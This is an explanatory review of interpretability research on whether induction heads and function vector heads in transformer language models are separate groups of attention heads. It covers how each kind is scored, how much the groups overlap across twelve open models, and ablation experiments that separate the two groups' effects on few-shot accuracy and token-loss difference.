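# Function vector heads and induction heads: whether they are separate groups of attention heads

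## Background: induction heads, function vector heads and how each is scored

Induction heads and function vector heads are two kinds of attention head, the component that carries information from earlier parts of a text to later ones in a transformer language model. An induction head continues repeated text. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". When a prompt demonstrates a task with a few worked examples, such as giving the opposite of a word, a function vector head carries a compact representation of that task.

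Induction heads and function vector heads were identified in separate lines of research, each with its own test, and researchers in each line have proposed their heads as an explanation of how a model learns from its prompt. A head could pass both tests, so finding out whether there are two groups of heads or one group under two names requires both measurements on the same models, as in Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Most of the evidence comes from open models (models whose weights anyone can download) with up to about 8 billion parameters.

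### What an attention head reads and writes

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself, and later layers can use the output of earlier layers only by reading it from the stream.

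Most layers have two parts. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately, while a set of attention heads moves information between tokens. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update of the last token's residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell} = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_{\ell} + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the MLP's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head number $j$. Because the heads' outputs simply add up, an experimenter can delete or replace one of them and leave the rest of the layer alone. Every experiment on individual heads relies on this.

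An attention head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream of each token. It takes a weighted average of these vectors over the current token and the earlier ones, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the current token's residual stream. The head calculates the weights, called its attention, separately. It forms a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each candidate token, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens to take information from is separable from what the head takes and how it writes it. The induction score measures which tokens the head attends to, while the function vector score depends on what the head takes from them and how it writes it.

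### Few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt specifies a task by example. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model completes with "Yellow". The model learns the task from the prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

Todd and colleagues mostly use prompts with ten example pairs. Each input is on a line starting with "Q:" and each output is on a line starting with "A:". The prompt ends with a new input and an empty "A:" for the model to complete. Many of their tasks are abstractive, meaning that the answer is not in the prompt and the model has to supply it from what it learned in training, such as a country's capital, a French translation or a past tense. In extractive tasks, the answer is in the prompt and the model has to select it, for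 example by picking the last item in a list.

### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by analyzing small transformers with two layers and no MLPs. In these models, two heads work in sequence to continue a repeated pattern. For example, they predict B after the text A B C D A, where each letter is a token.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. If B follows A, for example, the stream at B then contains the information that the previous token was A.

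In the sequence $[A][B]\dots[A]$, the second-layer induction head at the final A forms a query from A. Its keys come from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at B, the token after the earlier A. The head attends to B, and its output matrix converts what it reads there into a higher probability for B as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the second head's keys depend on the first head's output, and one-layer models in these experiments never developed it. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the second head attends to the first token of the text and has little effect. The rule also doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving a model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads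 still attended to the correct tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence from GPT-2, an older open model, of a second mechanism for induction heads. In this mechanism, the earlier head looks up the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. The paper defines an induction head by what it does, partly because the wiring of large models is hard to trace. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that would continue the repetition (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying).

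### The induction score

The score in common use covers only the attention half of that definition. Yin and Steinhardt draw 50 random tokens and write them out twice, as $r = r_1 r_2 \dots r_{50}\, r'_1 r'_2 \dots r'_{50}$. For a head $a$ they compute

$$S_I(a, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the head's attention from token $i$ of the second copy to the token that follows token $i$ in the first copy. (For $i = 50$ the first copy has no such token, and the natural reading is the first token of the second copy.) The score is normalized by the total attention, which puts it between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 random sequences. A head with a score of 0.6 places about 60% of its attention, on average, on the token that would continue the repetition. Older papers call much the same quantity the prefix-matching score.

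A high induction score does not guarantee that a head copies. Olsson and colleagues give prefix-matching and copying scores for three heads of a 13-billion-parameter model. One head, which takes part in translation, scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Another, which mostly repeats text literally, scores 0.75 and 0.89. Judged by the induction score alone, the translation head looks like the better induction head.

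### The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads narrowly, but argue that they might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. This argument depends on how one measures in-context learning. Their main measure was how much better a model predicts text when more of it has come before, rather than few-shot accuracy.

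The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The token-loss difference is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. Yin and Steinhardt use this sign, so a larger value means more help from context; Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stays there. Induction heads form in the same window. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, in geometric mean.

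Training could produce induction heads and in-context learning at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also ran interventions. In one experiment, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which builds the first step of the induction circuit into the model. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

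They also used ablation, which means removing a head's contribution and measuring how much worse the model gets. Researchers usually replace the head's output with either zeros (zero ablation) or its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation). Many later experiments prefer mean ablation because zeros can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. In the small models without MLPs, ablating induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference, which is strong evidence for those models. However, Olsson and colleagues point out that if two heads do similar work, removing one may hardly matter, so ablation can make each look less important than it is.

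Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, but they gave examples of versatile heads. One head that passed the random-token test also attended to sensible places in a made-up classification task, where "month, animal" lines carried the label 0, "month, fruit" lines the label 1, and so on for colours. From the position before each label, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct class. This task is similar to a few-shot task, and the result was an early sign that a head can meet the narrow copying definition and also do something more abstract. But a handful of examples cannot show that such heads account for most in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for large models correlational. They also offer a rival explanation, that other mechanisms that combine heads across layers form in the same training window and account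 for part of in-context learning.

### Task vectors and activation patching

In 2023, two groups working at the same time looked for where a model represents the task in a few-shot prompt, rather than starting with a kind of head and asking what it explains.

The main tool was activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves a component's output, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the same component's output with the saved one. If the second run now behaves like the first in some respect, the saved output carried the information responsible for that behavior.

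Hendel and colleagues applied this to the whole residual stream at one token. They gave a model demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow at an intermediate layer, which they call a task vector. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replaced the arrow's own vector with the task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that full few-shot prompts gave. Without demonstrations or patching, models reached only 10–20%.

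In a further test, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations in place and patched in the vector of a conflicting task. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into past tense and the vector came from a task that turned them into "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The method swaps everything in the residual stream at once, so it cannot show which components wrote the vector. Hendel and colleagues leave open how the model forms it, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper on the same method, still calls the mechanism poorly understood.

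### Function vectors and the FV score

Todd and colleagues began with a similar method. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a prompt with no examples. The model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a cleaner representation, they then looked for the individual heads that supply the task information.

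For each task $t$ they first collected ordinary few-shot prompts $P_t$ that the model answers correctly (100 of them, with ten pairs each) and averaged each head's output at the last token:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{t} = \frac{1}{|P_{t}|} \sum_{p_i^t \in P_{t}} a_{\ell j}(p_i^{t})$$

The prompts share a task but use different words, so the average should keep the head's contribution to the task and weaken any contribution tied to particular words.

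They then built prompts with shuffled labels, where each input stands next to an output that belongs to some other input. On such a prompt they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Write $a$ for the head, $\tilde{p}$ for the shuffled prompt, $y$ for its right answer and $P(y \mid \tilde{p})$ for the probability that the model gives to that answer. The causal indirect effect of the head is then

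$$E(a, \tilde{p}) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a \leftarrow \bar{a}^{t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

where the arrow marks the replacement of the head's output by its average for the task.

Averaging over the $n$ shuffled prompts of each task and then over all $T$ tasks gives the average indirect effect, which Yin and Steinhardt call the function vector score, or FV score:

$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = \frac{1}{nT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{n} E(a, \tilde{p}_{t,k})$$

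The numbers in this example are invented. The shuffled prompt is "hot → dry, big → slow, fast → cold, wet → small, early →", and the right answer is "late", to which the model gives a probability of 0.04. Replacing one head's output with its average from correct antonym prompts raises that probability to 0.10, an effect of 0.06. On a second shuffled prompt, the same replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.03 to 0.05, an effect of 0.02, so the head's average effect for antonyms is 0.04. If its average effect on a country-capital task is 0.02, and these are the only two tasks, its FV score is 0.03.

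Real scores are about that size. The highest is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so no single head has much effect by itself. The shuffled prompts still give the model some information, because the outputs in them come from the right category. Over six tasks, GPT-J answers 39.1% of these prompts correctly without any intervention. A head's score therefore measures only what the head adds to the model's performance on them.

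The function vector itself is the sum of the average outputs of the top-scoring heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^t$$

Todd and colleagues selected ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. Adding the resulting vector at layer 9 raised average accuracy over the six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled prompts, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at the same layer reached only 9.5% on prompts with no examples, so the model can use the task information from the selected heads much more readily. These accuracies cover only queries that the model also answers correctly when given ten proper examples, but the results without that filter are similar. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses the same average indirect effect to select heads that carry relations between objects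 in images.

### How one head can score high on both

The induction score measures where a head attends on random text, not what it does with the information. The FV score measures the effect of a head's average output on real tasks. Once that average is substituted for the head's output, where the head attends no longer affects the score. A head could easily score high on one measure and low on the other, but there are also reasons to expect some heads to score high on both.

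One reason is that the prompt's last token is the colon of a bare "A:", and every earlier "A:" is followed by an example output. A head that does only literal induction will therefore attend from the last token to the example outputs. If it also copies them, its output averaged over many country-capital prompts will be a blend of capital cities, and inserting that blend should raise the probability of capitals in general, including the right one. A simple copying head could get an FV score this way without representing the task in any deeper sense.

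Todd and colleagues did not test that possibility head by head, but they ran a related experiment. When they decoded function vectors into words, the country-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built artificial vectors that favour the same top 100 words as the real ones. On prompts without examples, the artificial country-capital vector reached 58.1% accuracy, against 83.2% for the real one. The artificial antonym vector reached 4.8%, against 48.2%. Favouring likely answers seems to explain a good part of the effect on capitals and very little of the effect on antonyms. This explanation fits less well when the artificial vectors match the real ones across the whole vocabulary instead of the top 100 words, because accuracy then rises to 39.6% for antonyms and falls to 29.0% for capitals.

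Todd and colleagues checked whether their ten GPT-J heads were induction heads. On few-shot prompts, the heads attend most strongly to the example outputs, as induction heads would. On repeated random tokens, only three of the ten had relatively high prefix-matching scores (0.49, 0.56 and 0.31). Several of the others showed the induction-like pattern on few-shot prompts but lost it on random text. Some heads outside the ten had high prefix-matching scores but low FV scores. They concluded that induction heads help form function vectors, along with other kinds of heads. The check covers ten heads in one model and sets no threshold for a high score, so whether the head at 0.31 belongs with the other two is a matter of judgement.

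Later work usually classifies heads by rank. Yin and Steinhardt define a model's induction heads as the top 2% of its heads by induction score, and its FV heads as the top 2% by FV score. They take this cutoff from Todd and colleagues, whose ten heads are 2.2% of GPT-J's total. Under this rule, every model has both kinds of head by definition, and a head just below the cutoff is excluded even if it scores far above the typical head.

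## How many heads the two groups share in twelve language models

Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in twelve open models on both tests and counted the heads in the top 2% on both. Seven of the models, including the smallest at 70 million parameters, belong to Pythia, a series built for studying how language models change with size and training. Four are sizes of GPT-2, and the last is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the FV score, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's effect over 37 few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues, with 100 prompts per task.

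Yin and Steinhardt published the paper in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The overlap, percentile and layer figures come from their February 2025 preprint. In the notes to their code, they write that the two kinds of head are "largely distinct but their scores are correlated".

### Shared heads at the 2% cutoff

In seven of the twelve models, no head belongs to both sets. In the other five, 5–15% of the induction heads are also function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the groups are "mostly distinct" and that it makes sense to study them as two mechanisms.

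The sets are small, so these percentages represent very few heads. The table shows 2% of each model's heads, rounded to the nearest whole head. The last column gives the probability that two sets of that size would share no heads if induction and FV scores were unrelated. These probabilities follow from the head counts alone and do not come from Yin and Steinhardt, who plot the overlap with randomly chosen heads as a baseline.

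| Heads in the model | Models | Heads in each set | One shared head, as a percentage | Chance of no shared head if the scores are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Pythia 70M | 1 | 100% | 98% |
| 128 | Pythia 1B | 3 | 33% | 93% |
| 144 | Pythia 160M, GPT-2 | 3 | 33% | 94% |
| 384 | Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 12.5% | 84% |
| 720 | GPT-2 Large | 14 | 7% | 76% |
| 1,024 | Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B | 20 | 5% | 67% |
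| 1,200 | GPT-2 XL | 24 | 4% | 61% |

Take a model with 1,024 heads, of which 20 are induction heads. If its 20 FV heads were a random draw, each would have a 20 in 1,024 chance of also being an induction head, so the two sets would share 20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4 heads on average. To get the probability of sharing none, draw the FV heads one at a time. The first misses the induction set with probability 1,004/1,024, the second with probability 1,003/1,023, and so on:

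$$\prod_{i=0}^{19} \frac{1004 - i}{1024 - i} \approx 0.67$$

Even in a model of this size, unrelated scores would usually produce no overlap, so an overlap of zero cannot show that a head with one function is less likely to have the other. It does rule out the two tests picking out the same heads, because the overlap would then be close to 100%.

The four models with 144 heads or fewer provide almost no evidence about whether the groups overlap more or less than chance. Their sets hold at most three heads, so a single shared head would be at least a third of the set. Since none of the twelve models has an overlap above 15%, all four must be among the seven with no shared heads. If the scores were unrelated, each of these four models would still have no shared heads at least 93% of the time.

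Among the remaining eight models, five have shared heads and three have none. In those five, an overlap of 5–15% amounts to one to three heads per model. If the scores were unrelated, only about two of the eight models would have any shared head, and the chance of five or more having one would be about 3%. This 3% figure treats the models as independent, which overstates the evidence because seven of the eight come from two families. Still, the overlap looks somewhat larger than expected by chance. With unrelated scores, a model with 1,024 heads would have one shared head 27% of the time, but three or more only 0.6% of the time.

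### Where each group ranks on the other score

A count of shared heads leaves out heads that narrowly miss being in both groups, so Yin and Steinhardt also checked where each group's heads rank among all of a model's heads on the other group's score. In most models, the FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads are in about the same range of FV scores.

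In a model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks between about 50th and 100th, while the top 2% includes only the first 20. Random sets of 20 heads would average about the 50th percentile, and few would average above the 65th. The percentiles are therefore much stronger evidence of a connection than the handful of shared heads.

The two findings are compatible. If a model's 20 FV heads were scattered at random over the top 150 ranks for induction, their average would be near the 93rd percentile, but only two or three would be in the top 20. The larger models roughly fit this pattern, although some have no shared heads.

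"Mostly distinct" is a fair description if it means that the heads with the highest scores on one test are usually not the ones with the highest scores on the other. But on this evidence, FV heads can still show induction behavior, and the two scores are not independent. An FV head is much more likely than a randomly chosen head in the same model to have an induction score well above that model's typical score.

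It is harder to tell how far above, because a percentile is only a rank. Yin and Steinhardt note that every model has a long tail of heads that score low on both tests. If nine tenths of the heads do almost no induction, a head needs only a modest induction score to reach the 90th percentile. Part of the association may therefore come from comparing FV heads with heads that do very little on either test. Comparing them with other heads that clearly use earlier text would be more demanding. Yin and Steinhardt plot both scores for every head, but because of this tail they do not rely on the correlation between them.

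The percentile's meaning is also somewhat unclear because Yin and Steinhardt give one value per model without specifying how they combine the heads in a set. They may have ranked each FV head and averaged the ranks, or averaged the induction scores and then ranked the average. The second method could give a high percentile even if most FV heads had low induction scores, as long as a few had very high ones.

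The heads in the induction sets score between about 0.3 and 0.5, and hardly any head in the twelve models scores above 0.5. This ceiling may come from how the score is normalized. If the total includes attention from the first copy of the random sequence, where nothing has repeated yet, even a perfect induction head would score only about 0.5. A head that scores 0.45 would then direct about 90% of its attention from the second copy to the right token. This normalization would not change how the heads rank.

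### The cutoff and the average over tasks

The 2% cutoff comes from Todd and colleagues, who chose heads to build function vectors. For models larger than GPT-J, they increased the number of heads roughly in proportion to the total, using 20 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The cutoff does not mark a natural gap between heads that have a function and heads that lack it, and a number that works well for building vectors may not be right for classifying heads.

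The overlap depends heavily on where the cutoffs are set. If the percentile describes a typical FV head, widening the induction set to the top 10% while keeping the FV set at the top 2% would probably make at least half of the FV heads count as induction heads. Todd and colleagues found a larger share in GPT-J, three heads out of ten, than in any of the twelve models, but they used a looser criterion as well as a different model.

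Yin and Steinhardt also enlarged both sets together, up to 20% of a model's heads, because their removal experiments go that far. The overlap grows with the sets. When each set contains 20% of the heads, the overlap is about 20% to 40% in the eight models with 384 heads or more. Much of that growth is expected by chance, since two unrelated sets of this size would share about a fifth of their members. The overlap at this cutoff is therefore at most about twice what chance would give.

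The association probably looks weaker here than in the percentiles because most heads beyond the top few percent have FV scores close to zero, and small chance differences in the prompts can change their ranking. A wide cutoff fills the FV set with heads that carry little task information, which dilutes any connection among the top heads. A strict cutoff excludes those heads, but also heads with a real but weaker effect. Neither percentage is the true overlap, and an overlap figure is hard to interpret without its cutoff and the matching chance level.

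Averaging over tasks also affects which heads enter the FV set. In an invented example, one head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.10 on three translation tasks and has no effect on the other 34 tasks, so its FV score is 0.30 / 37 ≈ 0.008. Another head that adds 0.02 on every task scores 0.02 and ranks well above the first, although the first matters much more for translation. Averaging therefore favors heads that help with many tasks, and a count based on translation alone could give a different overlap.

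Todd and colleagues found that the top heads in their models have strong effects across many tasks, so the average is a reasonable summary for those heads. It is less informative about specialized heads further down the ranking. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Thirteen of the 37 are extractive, and a head that helps select words from the prompt can get much of its score from those. The induction score, by contrast, comes from a single kind of test on random tokens.

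### Layers

Yin and Steinhardt report that induction heads generally sit in early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper. They take this as another sign that the two mechanisms differ and speculate that the deeper heads perform more abstract computations.

The difference in depth is less clear in individual models. Yin and Steinhardt ran a t-test on each model. The p-value estimates how often a difference at least this large would arise if the two groups had the same average depth. It is about 0.05 or lower in only three models: the smallest GPT-2 (0.05), Pythia 160M (0.02) and Pythia 410M (0.05). In the first two, each group has three heads. Pythia 70M has one head in each group, so the test gives no result.

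The test should be most likely to find a difference in the four models with the largest sets, but the p-values there are 0.11 in Pythia 2.8B, 0.68 in both Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, and 0.83 in Llama 2. In Llama 2 and GPT-2 Large, the induction heads are slightly deeper on average than the FV heads. In the other nine models with a result, the FV heads are deeper on average, as expected. If the direction in each model were a coin toss, at least nine of eleven would agree about 7% of the time, so the results give some support for a small shift in depth across the models as a whole.

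Average depth is weak evidence of whether two groups share heads. Every layer has several heads, so two groups can occupy the same layers without sharing any. They can also differ in average depth and still share some heads.

### Models with weak or doubtful function vector heads

Across the twelve models, the highest FV score ranges from about 0.004 in Pythia 70M to about 0.12 in Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B. It is about 0.015 in Llama 2 and between roughly 0.03 and 0.08 in the other eight. Yin and Steinhardt find no clear trend with model size. Induction scores vary much less from model to model, so the selection of induction heads is more reliable.

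In Pythia 70M, the top-ranked head raises the probability of the right answer by less than half a percentage point on average, and other heads lower it by about as much. With effects this small, the single head in the FV set may be there because of noise. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for FV heads to emerge. If so, the overlap of zero comes from comparing an induction head with a head that isn't really an FV head.

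Llama 2 has low scores even though it is one of the two largest models and is good at few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that differences in architecture may be the cause, but leave this to further experiments. Alternatively, Llama 2 may spread the task information over more heads, so that each has a smaller effect when inserted alone. The lowest-scoring heads included in its FV set add about half a percentage point or less, so small changes in the prompts or tasks could move heads across the cutoff.

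Yin and Steinhardt ran a second test to check whether the selected heads work together. For each of 40 tasks, they built a function vector from each model's top 2% FV heads. They added the vector a third of the way through the model's layers while it processed prompts with shuffled labels, using 1,000 new examples per task. They repeated the procedure with vectors built from random heads. In most models, including Llama 2, the vectors from FV heads restored most of the model's accuracy on prompts with correct labels. Todd and colleagues had also found that function vectors work in all three sizes of Llama 2 they tried. Llama 2's FV heads therefore do seem to carry task information, even though their individual scores are low.

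The exception is Pythia 2.8B, where adding the vector did not restore the lost accuracy. The individual scores do not predict this, since its top FV score is about 0.05, much like that of Pythia 6.9B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the cause may be head dimension, the length of the vectors a head computes internally. It is 80 in Pythia 2.8B, compared with 128 in several models they consider similar in size. Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have the highest FV scores, also have larger head dimensions (256 and 128) than most models near their size. Yin and Steinhardt treat this as preliminary evidence that a high head dimension relative to model size predicts strong function vectors.

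Pythia 6.9B counts against that explanation. Its head dimension of 128 is smaller relative to its parameter count than 80 is for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, yet its function vector works. The choice of layer could also explain the failure. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector's effect depends strongly on the layer where it is added and drops sharply in late layers. Yin and Steinhardt used the same relative depth in every model, so a vector that failed there might work at another layer.

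If the layer was the problem, the 20 heads in Pythia 2.8B may be ordinary FV heads. If no layer works, each head slightly raises the probability of the right answer, but the group doesn't carry a usable representation of the task, and "FV head" is a poor name for them. This uncertainty matters for the overlap because a count of shared heads is most informative in models with more than 1,000 heads, and Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 are two of the four models that large.

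## Removing one group of heads while keeping the other

Two groups of heads with few members in common could still do the same job, and ablation can test whether they do. If removing induction heads damages one ability and removing FV heads damages another, the groups differ in function as well as in their scores.

Simply removing the top heads on each list is a poor test because the lists share more heads as the cutoff is loosened. For example, removing the top 10% of a model's heads by induction score would probably also remove at least half of its FV heads. If few-shot accuracy then falls, the loss of those FV heads may be the only cause.

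When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by score alone, removing FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and removing induction heads hurt it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effect of removing induction heads approached that of removing FV heads, as expected if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

### How ablation with exclusion works

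Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment while protecting the top heads on the other list, a method they call ablation with exclusion. To remove 5% of the heads in a 1,024-head model by induction score, one sets aside the 20 heads with the highest FV scores and removes the 51 remaining heads with the highest induction scores. Lower-ranked heads replace any protected ones, so the number removed stays the same. To remove FV heads, one swaps the roles of the two scores.

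They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each of the twelve models and compared the results with those from the intact model and from removing random heads. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, here taken over their task dataset. The average has to cover a mix of tasks, because an FV head's average output on a single task is the information that the ablation should remove. The findings also held when they replaced the output with zeros or with the output of another random head.

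To avoid selecting heads on the tasks used for testing, they randomly split the 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues, using 26 to compute FV scores and 11 to measure accuracy. They added eight new tasks to the 11. Four were variations on existing tasks, and four tested whether a model can track which attribute belongs to which entity. The resulting 19 evaluation tasks had 100 prompts each, with ten example pairs and one query per prompt.

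### Effects on few-shot accuracy

In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still clearly reduced accuracy, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. Yin and Steinhardt present these results as curves, without a table of accuracies, and base their conclusions on which curve falls further.

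In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. This fits the trend with size but is weak evidence for it, because the exclusion rule exempts only one head from removal in this model and the FV ranking may be mostly noise. A model this small also starts with lower few-shot accuracy, so removing heads can reduce it less.

The comparison favors FV heads because they were chosen for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads were chosen for their attention on random text. FV heads would therefore probably matter more for few-shot accuracy even if the two groups did not have separate functions. Selecting heads on some tasks and testing them on others prevents a head from being selected for its effect on the test tasks, but it does not remove this advantage.

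Another problem is that the random baseline can also remove FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt describe it as randomly sampled heads and don't mention excluding any. In a 1,024-head model, a random 20% would include about four of the top 20 FV heads on average, while the induction ablation with exclusion includes none. So even if induction heads matter more than ordinary heads, the comparison might not show it. The problem is small when few heads are removed and grows with the percentage. A fairer baseline would sample only from heads outside the top 2% by FV score.

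### Effects on the token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt also used 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection, to measure the token-loss difference, which is the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In their smallest models, removing either group of heads affected this difference no more than removing random heads. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top FV heads affected it more than removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads, although the gap shrank as models grew.

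Induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference, while FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy. This is better evidence for separate functions than the few-shot result alone, because the way the FV score selects heads cannot explain the token-loss result. Yin and Steinhardt overstate this when they write in one summary that FV heads strongly influence few-shot accuracy but not the token-loss difference. Their detailed results show a difference of degree that narrows in larger models.

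In the preprint *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation with exclusion on three newly trained models: an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, one that began with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and one that applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

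However, when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. How much few-shot learning depends on induction heads therefore varies with a model's design, even among models of similar depth trained on the same text. Findings from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 may not fully apply to other designs.

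They also measured how much the loss rose at each position in a text when they removed 9% of the heads. After the first few tokens, the increase from removing FV heads stayed roughly constant, while the increase from removing induction heads grew with position. In the ordinary model, removing FV heads still raised the loss more, even late in the text.

The two measures disagree partly because the token-loss difference does not change when removing heads hurts early and late predictions equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intact model has a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If removing FV heads raises both losses by 0.3, the difference is still 0.4. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.1 on the 50th token and 0.2 on the 500th, the difference falls to 0.3, although the model predicts better at both positions than it does without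 its FV heads.

Olsson and colleagues based their claim about induction heads on this measure, so their results can be correct without showing that induction heads drive few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason their findings differ from earlier ones.

### Earlier evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly and found large effects from removing induction heads, so the choice of measure cannot explain every disagreement. They studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score alone and mean-ablated the top 1% and 3%, about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B.

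Some of their tasks involve abstract patterns with meaningless labels. In the repetition task, for example, the model must label sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the tasks. Random guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

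| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% induction removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% induction removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
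| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 2 labels, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 4 labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut that improvement by 63.8% on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the same removal brought accuracy with ten examples below accuracy with none. But on hate-speech detection, removing induction heads did not reduce the improvement much more than removing random heads did.

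Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) provide older, less direct evidence in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. They estimated the importance of each of the 4,608 heads in OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters, on 14 language tasks, then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads.

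Bansal and colleagues removed heads from least to most important and added up the prefix-matching scores of those that remained, to see whether the important heads were induction heads. The total fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only after they had removed 40% of the heads, so the least important heads were mostly poor at prefix matching. Yin and Steinhardt cite this work alongside Crosbie and Shutova as showing that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy. But Bansal and colleagues never removed induction heads as a group. The correlation they found between importance and prefix matching would also appear if FV heads were mainly responsible for few-shot accuracy and tended to have raised induction scores.

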